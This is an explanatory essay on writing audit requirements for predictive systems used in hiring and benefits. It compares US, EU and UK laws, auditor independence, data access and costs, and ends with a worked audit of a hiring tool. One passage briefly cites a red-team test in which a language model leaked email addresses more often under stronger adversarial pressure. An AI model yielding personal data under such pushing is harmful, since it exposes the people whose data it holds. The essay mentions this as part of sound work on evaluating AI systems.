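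Enforcement looks limited. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and in most cases a company first gets 60 days to fix a violation. The legislature gave the Attorney General's department $46,190 for the year to implement the law, assuming the work would need two-fifths of one employee.

People can still sue under the state's existing discrimination laws. The new law helps them by requiring courts to divide fault between the vendor and the deployer, and by barring either from using a contract to make the other pay for its own discrimination. This gives vendors a reason to test their systems even though no regulator will ask to see the results.

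### A law nobody enforced

The 2024 Act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, after earlier delays. The AI company x.AI challenged it in federal court. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that the court temporarily blocked enforcement of the Act on 27 April. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May. Attorney General Phil Weiser then confirmed that he would not enforce the old law over the summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

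The repeal doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, so the old act's duties may technically have been in force for the second half of 2026, but companies had little reason to comply with them.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned in May that x.AI's pending challenge might delay the new law too. Lowenstein Sandler says a Trump administration executive order against state AI laws has added to the uncertainty.

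### California, Illinois and the UK

California regulates predictive systems through separate privacy and employment rules. From 1 January 2027, its privacy rules require businesses to notify people before using automated technology to make significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or healthcare. People can ask how the business used the technology and can sometimes opt out. The business must also write a risk assessment, which the state's privacy agency can demand to see.

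These rules apply only if the technology replaces human judgement or comes close to doing so. A business is exempt if someone who understands the output and has the power to change the decision considers the output along with other information. This could improve decisions, but a recruiter could also approve hundreds of recommendations a day without properly reviewing them while the employer claims to be exempt.

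An employer can refuse an applicant's request to opt out if it uses the tool only to judge whether the applicant can do the job, and the tool works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. This is close to a validity requirement, although the rules don't prescribe a test.

California's civil-rights rules, in force since October 2025, confirm that employment discrimination law covers automated systems. They don't require testing, but a court can consider whether an employer tested for bias, how well and how recently, and what it did about the results. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years. These rules weaken the case for keeping bias tests under attorney-client privilege, because an employer that wants credit for its tests will have to show them to the court.

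Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers and applicants when they use AI in employment decisions. It also bars employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, or using postcodes as a substitute for protected characteristics. An older Illinois law requires something closer to an audit. If an employer relies solely on AI analysis of video interviews to decide which applicants to interview in person, it must report to the state each year the race and ethnicity of those it chose and those it rejected.

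In the UK, public bodies must consider how their policies affect equality. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not taking reasonable steps to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The court held that the vendor's trade secrets did not excuse this failure. The same reasoning should apply to a council that buys a tool to score benefit claims, but private companies don't have this duty. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has since pointed out gaps between regulators, but its recommendations don't bind the government.

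### The laws side by side

| Law | Systems covered | Who assesses | What they must test | Who sees the result | What a regulator may inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Listed uses, including hiring, credit, benefits and policing | Usually the vendor | Accuracy, data, bias and other foreseeable risks | Regulators on request; deployers get the accuracy figures | Documents, development data and, as a last resort, source code |
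| Colorado's 2024 Act, never enforced | High-risk systems in areas such as jobs, loans and housing | The deployer | Risk of discrimination, every year | The Attorney General on request | Risk programmes, assessments and records |
| Colorado's 2026 law, from January 2027 | Systems that influence decisions in seven areas | Nobody | Nothing | No test result; rejected people get an explanation | Records of compliance |
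| California privacy rules, from January 2027 | Systems that replace human judgement in five areas | The business | Risks to privacy, weighed against benefits | The privacy agency on request | Risk assessments |
| California employment rules, since 2025 | Automated systems in employment | Nobody has to | Nothing, but testing can help a defence | The court, if someone sues | Four years of records |
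| Illinois employment law, since 2026 | AI in employment decisions | Nobody has to | Nothing | No test result; workers get a notice | Evidence relevant to a complaint |
| New York City's Local Law 144, since 2023 | Hiring and promotion tools with enough weight in the decision | An independent auditor | Selection or scoring rates by sex and race | The public | Published audits and, according to the State Comptroller, unpublished violations |

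New York's law requires the narrowest test, but it is the only one of these laws that requires an independent auditor or public results. The EU's requires by far the broadest test, but hardly anyone outside the company will see the results.

### The case for narrowing and delay

The amending regulation gives three reasons for the EU's delay: technical standards were late, national authorities were being set up slowly, and keeping the original date would have raised compliance costs too much. A vendor that tested its system in the summer of 2026 might have had to repeat the work when the standard on bias was published.

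The law firm Lathrop GPM reports that businesses in Colorado objected to the 2024 Act's broad duties on risk management and impact assessment. Their objection was reasonable, because an assessment that a company writes about itself and files away can easily become a formality. Even among New York's independent audits, one used randomly generated scores. By contrast, an explanation and a human review might get an applicant like Dana an interview.

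But the 2024 Act would also have given people explanations, corrections and appeals. The new law mostly removed the duties to check the system as a whole, and individual rights can't replace them. Under the new law, every capable applicant whom a hiring tool wrongly rejects could receive a truthful letter saying a low score led to the rejection, but none of them could tell from the letter how often the tool makes that mistake.

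Delay can also let disparities like the one in Dutch student grants continue unnoticed. Vendors and deployers can compare scores with outcomes without a finished standard. The missing standards are a reasonable argument for a later start date, but not for letting a private employer use an untested system indefinitely because its vendor sold the first copy before that date.

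## How should a regulator write an audit requirement?

A regulator should collect a few standard figures from every organisation that uses a high-risk predictive system, and order a full audit of a smaller number. It should choose the auditors, and the industry should pay for them through a levy. No law described so far works this way, but most of its parts appear in proposals by people who have studied New York's audits, surveyed auditors or compared audits in other industries.

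### Narrow rules and broad rules

Costanza-Chock and colleagues surveyed 152 auditors, researchers, campaigners and others involved in AI auditing for *Who Audits the Auditors?*. Almost all (95%) wanted the law to require audits, but respondents split over whether it should define what an audit includes (47%) or provide only standards and guidelines (53%). Liz O'Sullivan and Cathy O'Neil each ran an audit company. O'Sullivan worried that a vague requirement would attract "disingenuous businesses" selling worthless audits, while O'Neil worried that lawmakers would define audits too narrowly.

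Narrow numeric tests are cheap and easy to enforce. Two auditors with the same data should calculate the same impact ratio, although New York's auditors sometimes disagreed about which group to compare the others with. A regulator can also see at once if an employer hasn't reported one. Broad audits rely on judgement, which varies. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which food-safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. Vague duties also produce empty paperwork. When American companies had to report on climate change, some gave detailed figures, some used stock phrases and some wrote nothing.

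But a narrow test can't detect a badly chosen target variable or a score that predicts almost nothing. Very detailed rules can also make auditors worse at noticing anything unusual, because they learn to check only what the rules list. Inspectors' judgement can also improve. In a randomised trial, training and peer review made food inspections more accurate and consistent.

A regulator can also make broad audits comparable by standardising how auditors turn findings into grades. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) lists 70 risks and describes a procedure in which auditors convert each test's numerical result into a severity from 0 to 5, and the worst severity determines a grade from A to E. In the paper's example, a language model gets an E after revealing email addresses in 0%, 51% or 84% of trials, depending on how hard the tester pushed. The average,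 45%, would have hidden that the model was safe only against the weakest attack.

An auditor could grade a hiring tool the same way, by the job where it does the most harm. But the worst result among many is often due to chance, so the rule would need a minimum sample size or a significance test. Eticas, the audit firm behind the taxonomy, keeps most of its severity thresholds private. A regulator that uses grades should publish its thresholds so that other auditors can reproduce the grades.

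A tiered rule gets much of the benefit of both approaches. Every deployer reports standard figures, and the regulator orders a full audit if the figures look bad, if complaints form a pattern or if the deployer is drawn at random. Raji and colleagues found that public inspectors with limited resources often choose targets by risk or complaints. The random draw is also needed because many of the harms in question don't show up in the figures. If the regulator draws 5% of deployers a year, each has about a 40% chance of at least one full audit within ten years (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Companies will still try to make their figures look good enough to avoid triggering an audit.

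### What the audit covers

The rule first has to specify whether the audit covers the vendor's model, one deployer's settings, or the whole decision process. Auditing the model is cheapest, because one audit can serve every customer, but it can't show the effects of an employer's threshold or its recruiters' decisions. Gerchick and colleagues argue that auditors should study hiring tools as part of the full process, including the other software and people involved. Such an audit finds more, but every deployer needs its own.

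A regulator can divide the work by having an auditor check each version of the model once, so that a deployer's audit covers only its own settings, staff and results. This also matches opinion in the field, since 86% of the people Costanza-Chock and colleagues surveyed thought vendors and their clients were both responsible for bias in a purchased tool.

The next clause lists the harms to audit. Raji and colleagues recommend asking precise questions, such as whether an advertising platform breaks a particular part of the Fair Housing Act, rather than "Is there bias?" Few benefits offices need an audit of all 70 risks in the Eticas taxonomy, which include environmental impact. A shorter list could cover unequal selection, inaccurate scores, irrelevant inputs, burdens on people wrongly flagged, and appeals that don't work, with a measure for each. The auditor should also have to report any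 other serious harm, because no list will be complete.

Someone also has to examine the system's objective. Ragnedda and Ruiu propose that every audit of an important system answer four questions:

- Who defined the problem?
- Who controls the system?
- Who receives the benefits and bears the errors?
- Who can contest a decision?

The question about control covers contracts. Before buying a system, a council should know whether it can switch vendors or shut the system down without losing essential data. To answer the question about benefits, an agency would have to count the burdens it has passed on to other people. If software saves an agency £200,000 in staff time but makes applicants spend 30,000 extra hours finding documents, the audit should report both figures.

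An auditor can establish these facts but has no special authority to decide whether a welfare agency should be predicting fraud. The rule should therefore have the auditor record the answers and the regulator judge them. Ragnedda and Ruiu think existing impact assessments and procurement reviews could include the four questions, so no new agency would be needed.

### Which people, measures and data

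Gerchick and colleagues want audits to cover more groups than New York's do, including those defined by age, disability and pregnancy. Testing more groups means smaller samples and more false alarms, so the rule should require auditors to report sample sizes and uncertainty ranges as well as ratios. They also want auditors to report selection rates for applicants whose race or sex is unknown, and to measure disparities across the whole range of scores and at the thresholds employers use. Deployers would submit the results in a standard, machine-readable format, with the tool's version number and the dates the data covers. Once a vendor has programmed its software to produce the file, adding a figure should take very little work.

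The choice between real and test data is harder. A rule that accepts only real records makes it impossible to audit a system before its first use, but one that accepts test data without limits lets companies submit invented scores, as happened in New York. A regulator could accept test data for a provisional approval that expires after six months, when the deployer should have real records. Paired test applications would still be useful after that for checking whether irrelevant inputs affect the system's output.

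The rule should also specify how an auditor reaches a conclusion. Financial auditors have to give one, and Gerchick and colleagues suggest that AI auditors do the same under published guidelines. An applicant can understand "pass" or "fail" more easily than 23 impact ratios, but a company will advertise a pass as proof that its system is fair. A separate conclusion for each harm, including "not tested" where that is true, would be harder to misuse.

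### When to audit again

A yearly audit is easy to schedule, but a vendor may retrain its model a week after the audit ends. Annual deadlines also don't guarantee fresh evidence. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports from New York for 2023 but could find a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of them. Some of the follow-ups seemed to use data from the same period as the 2023 reports.

The continuous auditing that Vadlamani and colleagues propose would catch changes sooner, but it would also produce more false alarms. If each of 12 independent monthly tests has a 5% risk of a false alarm, a compliant system has about a 46% chance of at least one in a year. A simple correction is to lower the risk for each test to about 0.4% (5% divided by 12), though the tests will then miss more small problems.

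Automated checks also can't interview applicants or question the choice of target variable. They are probably best used to trigger a full audit. Other triggers should include retraining, a new threshold, use for a different kind of job, and a cluster of complaints.

Complaints can be informative. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which complaints about nursing homes predicted the results of later inspections. They recommend a national system for reporting harm from algorithms, but warn that people in low-income and minority neighbourhoods complain less about some problems. A regulator that relied on complaints alone would neglect these people.

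Surprise inspections work better than announced ones for some purposes. A study of 205 English hospitals found that patients rated them cleaner during inspection periods. A software auditor can get the advantage of surprise by choosing which months to examine only after those months have passed, as long as the law requires deployers to keep complete logs.

### Access, and what happened under the Digital Services Act

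The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) shows how an access rule works in practice. It covers large online platforms and search engines, not hiring or welfare systems, but in both cases outsiders need a company's private data. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which can order a platform to give them data for studying "systemic risks", such as risks to elections.

*Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, lists seven conditions for access. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure, show that they need it, study systemic risks in the EU, and publish their results free of charge.

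The results so far are modest. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that national regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them. The law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, written after the Irish regulator published guidance in February 2026, says that the regulator had not yet used its power to request data for anyone. Most of the platforms covered are based in Ireland, so most applications depend on the Irish regulator.

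In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe one of the first rejections. On 28 October 2025, the day the online portal opened, their team applied for TikTok data to study paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They received a rejection about 80 working days later. The application failed five of the seven conditions, although two of the three researchers had taken part in a pilot of the procedure. Their proof that they worked for universities failed because the documents were not in an official language of the deciding authority.

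Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame and think strict safeguards are right for such sensitive data. They advise other researchers to treat an application as a legal procedure and involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start. Large universities can do this, but a small charity that audits benefit systems may not be able to. An audit rule could avoid much of the delay by requiring auditors to be vetted only once, when they are accredited, and by setting security standards in advance.

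The access clause in an audit rule should also name what it covers: individual inputs, scores, model versions, staff decisions, later outcomes, complaints and the documents that explain the target variable. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that the DSA never defines "data", and argues that platforms take advantage of this by offering only aggregated, anonymised datasets that they have defined themselves.

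Penalties have the clearest record of any part of the DSA. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the Act, as Marsh and Seiling (2026) recount in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*. The case partly concerned researchers' access to public data, which falls under a separate provision from private data. It shows that the Commission will punish a refusal, but it does not yet show that regulators can get private data to researchers quickly.

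A company that openly refuses access is easy to identify, so the rule can simply treat refusal as a failed audit and make the deployer stop using the system. Concealment is different because the regulator may never discover it. To deter a company that cares only about money, the rule needs

fine > gain from hiding the records / probability of being caught

If hiding a bad result saves £100,000 and the chance of being caught is 5%, the fine has to exceed £2 million.

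### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Evidence suggests that auditors are more lenient with clients who can replace them. Raji and colleagues cite a two-year randomised trial of environmental audits, in which auditors were more accurate when a common fund paid them than when the audited company did. Car owners who can choose their emissions inspector tend to pick a lenient one. In a study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, auditors were more lenient with companies they had audited before.

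A similar problem arises when auditors sell other services to the companies they audit. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned both audit and consulting fees from Enron, an energy company that overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. Congress responded by creating a board to oversee the auditors of public companies, and Raji and colleagues suggest a similar board for AI audits.

The main alternative is to let companies choose from accredited auditors, which is quicker and lets them find someone who understands their industry. Among the schemes Raji and colleagues compared, every one in which companies chose and paid their own third-party auditor required the auditor to be accredited. But accreditation doesn't remove the auditor's incentive to please the client, and Gerchick and colleagues warn of "opinion shopping", where a company tries auditors until one gives a good result. Having the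 regulator assign auditors at random from an accredited pool would prevent this.

Accreditation was one of the least popular options in Costanza-Chock and colleagues' survey, partly because it could become a rubber stamp or exclude journalists and community groups. Raji and colleagues still favour it if it is open to public-interest groups, law firms and journalists. They prefer it to government licensing, which tends to reduce the supply of services.

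The pool of auditors may be narrow without a deliberate effort to widen it. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes a market that traditional audit firms, standards bodies and venture capital are already shaping. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) argues that audits by researchers and civil society are vital to oversight in the EU. Those groups need permission to audit and also funding, which could come from a common fund.

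Whether to require auditor rotation is less clear. A new auditor may notice things that the last one stopped questioning, but will need weeks to learn how the system works. Studies of mandatory rotation in finance have had mixed results, so a regulator could require a new lead auditor every few years and keep the rest of the team.

### What would it cost?

Reliable prices for AI audits are hard to find. Raji and colleagues cite a study that found American public companies spent an average of $2.2 million each to comply with the financial reporting rules that followed the Enron scandal. That figure shows that audit rules can become expensive, but it is a poor guide to the cost of auditing a hiring tool, because it covers far more than one audit and public companies are large. The auditors whom Costanza-Chock and colleagues surveyed named cost as one of their two biggest barriers, along with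 companies' unwillingness to be audited.

A tiered rule spreads the expense of audits. Suppose a full audit costs £64,000, made up of 60 days of work at £800 a day and £16,000 to pay test participants. If 2,000 employers use covered tools and the regulator audits 100 of them a year, the audits cost £6.4 million. A levy split equally among all 2,000 would be £3,200 each. These prices are invented, but at any price each employer's share would be a twentieth of the cost of an audit. The levy could instead depend on how many people each employer scores, so that small employers pay less.

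The regulator needs staff too. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2022, would have given the Federal Trade Commission 75 new positions, whereas Colorado budgeted for two-fifths of one employee. A regulator with so few staff could run a public register of standard figures but could not supervise full audits.

### Publishing the results and acting on them

Gerchick and colleagues recommend that companies send every audit to the regulator, which would publish them all in one place and keep the old ones. They also want each audit to name the people responsible for acting on it. In Costanza-Chock and colleagues' survey, 82% of respondents wanted mandatory disclosure, but they disagreed about how much to disclose, with 42% wanting the full code, method and results and 39% wanting only the main figures.

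Full publication lets other experts find mistakes, but it may expose trade secrets and give companies a reason to resist a thorough audit. Raji and colleagues suggest a register that makes only summaries available, either to everyone or to vetted people who ask for them. In another compromise, from American financial regulation, the board that oversees audit firms keeps certain defects in a firm's work private if the firm fixes them within 12 months. For a system that makes decisions about people, 12 months would be too long to keep a serious defect from those it has harmed.

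Publication alone often changes little. In the survey, 80% of auditors had recommended changes that their clients did not make, and 65% said clients wouldn't commit to fixing problems by a set date. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that FTI Consulting, the auditor of the pornography site Pornhub, rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Platforms pay for their own audits under the DSA, so this is a counterexample to the worry that paid auditors will favor their clients. But Pornhub again refused to check ages across its whole site, arguing that this would threaten adults' privacy and push users to less safe sites.

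The rule therefore needs to set a consequence for each kind of failure. For a moderate problem, the deployer might have to fix it by a deadline and pay for a retest. For a severe one, the deployer should have to stop using the system until it is fixed. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend that employers register a compliant audit before they first use a tool, which would let a regulator act against an employer that has published nothing.

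### Do audits make bad systems look legitimate?

Some critics think better-written audit requirements won't solve the main problem. *Fairness Audits as Theater* (2026), a blog post published by the machine-learning conference ICLR, argues that audits give companies legal protection and good publicity while the harm continues. It says the company's own auditor picks a convenient measure, the report reassures everyone, and regulators look no further. Ragnedda and Ruiu describe a related risk they call "bias laundering," in which a political choice about what to predict becomes a technical target and an audit then makes it look authoritative.

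Companies do use audits this way. Raji and colleagues report that the facial recognition company Clearview AI advertised perfect accuracy for every demographic group, citing a method from the American Civil Liberties Union. High accuracy would not resolve the legal complaints about how it had collected people's photographs. Even calling a review an "audit" may overstate what it can deliver. Meredith Whittaker, then faculty director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that AI auditing was still largely "an aspirational category".

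A regulator can address some of this by banning general claims such as "independently audited for bias" unless the company also states what the auditor tested. The deeper objection is that some systems shouldn't exist, however well they perform. The best reply is that an audit can lead to the system being withdrawn. In its risk framework, NIST already asks organisations to decide whether to go ahead with a system at all, and Amsterdam abandoned its welfare software after a pilot.

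But Amsterdam stopped by choice, and a regulator may hesitate to shut down a system on which an agency has spent millions. Permission to use a high-risk system could therefore expire after, say, three years unless the deployer shows that the system still works and is still justified. The regulator would have to extend the permission if its own backlog delayed the review.

*Fairness Audits as Theater* goes further and proposes letting affected communities veto a system. This would protect people whom officials ignore, but it is hard to know who could exercise the veto for everyone who might apply for a job. It would also let benefit claimants block any fraud check, including a fair one. The paper's other proposal is easier to adopt. If one group's false positive rate is more than 20% higher than the others', the deployer may not use the system without a written justification. A regulator could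 apply the same approach to a system whose flags are wrong equally often for every group.

### One hiring tool, from data request to decision

Suppose a regulator adopts this rule for hiring tools.

| Clause | What the rule says |
|---|---|
| Unit | The vendor's model, and each employer's threshold, recruiters and application process |
| Harms | Unequal selection, inaccurate scores, irrelevant inputs, failed corrections and any other serious harm |
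| People and measures | Everyone who starts an application, with results at the real threshold |
| Data | Real records, plus paired test applications |
| Timing | Standard figures every year; a full audit after a major change, a pattern of complaints or a random draw |
| Access | Complete records within 30 days; refusal counts as failure |
| Auditor | Accredited, assigned by the regulator, paid from a levy and barred from selling other services to the employer or vendor |
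| Publication | A public summary with a conclusion for each harm; the full report goes to the regulator |
| Result | Fix and retest by a deadline; withdrawal if the retest fails |

Dana's employer uses a tool that its vendor also sells to 59 other companies. In its yearly figures, the employer reports that it shortlisted 2,250 of 7,500 men (30%) and 1,305 of 4,500 women (29%). The impact ratio is 0.97 and the gap isn't statistically significant, so the figures don't trigger an audit. The employer then comes up in the random draw.

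On day 1, the regulator asks the employer for every application, with its inputs, score, model version and the recruiter's decision. It asks the vendor for a test copy of the model and the documents that explain the target. The employer sends 12,000 records on day 25. The auditor checks this against the recruitment website's count, which shows that 12,900 people started an application. The missing 900 gave up during the timed online test, and 600 of them were women. With these people included, the selection rates are 28.8% for men and 25.6% for women. The ratio is still 0.89, but chance is now very unlikely to explain the gap. In interviews, several women say they were looking after children and couldn't pause the test.

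To test whether irrelevant inputs affect decisions, the auditor submits 628 applications, once from each of two browsers. The rule allows at most two decisions to change, but 31 do. One browser loads the questions more slowly, and the tool counts the loading time as thinking time.

**Accuracy.** According to the vendor's documents, people the tool shortlists are 30 percentage points more likely to be good at the job than people it rejects. To check this, the auditor randomly selects 200 shortlisted and 200 rejected applicants and pays each £40 to do a practical exercise. Assessors mark it without knowing the tool's scores. Of the shortlisted applicants, 110 (55%) pass, compared with 90 (45%) of the rejected ones. The gap is 10 points, with a plausible range of roughly 0 to 20, so the vendor's claim of 30 is wrong for this employer.

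If the same percentages hold for all 12,000 completed applications, the employer shortlisted about 1,955 capable people and rejected about 3,800, or 66% of the capable applicants. A lottery for the same number of places would have rejected 70%. An exercise can't measure everything a supervisor does, and some people will refuse to take part, but the result is far too poor for the employer to rely on the tool.

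Sixty applicants had asked the employer to correct their records. The employer took 47 days on average to reply but 21 days to fill a vacancy, so most corrections came too late to help.

The auditor reports on day 120, and the employer and vendor get 30 days to point out factual errors. On day 160 the regulator orders the employer to stop using response times in the score, to let people pause the test, and to answer correction requests before it fills a vacancy. The vendor has to tell its other 59 customers about the browser fault. The public summary states that the tool passed on selection rates among completed applications and failed on accuracy, irrelevant inputs and corrections.

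The employer has 90 days to prepare for a retest. By then the browser fault has gone, but in a new sample of 400 people, 56% of those shortlisted and 47% of those rejected pass the exercise. The regulator withdraws permission to use the tool for this job. The employer can apply again with a better version, or shortlist people using a practical exercise of its own. It could also go back to having recruiters read CVs. They might predict no better than the tool did, and this rule wouldn't require the employer to check.
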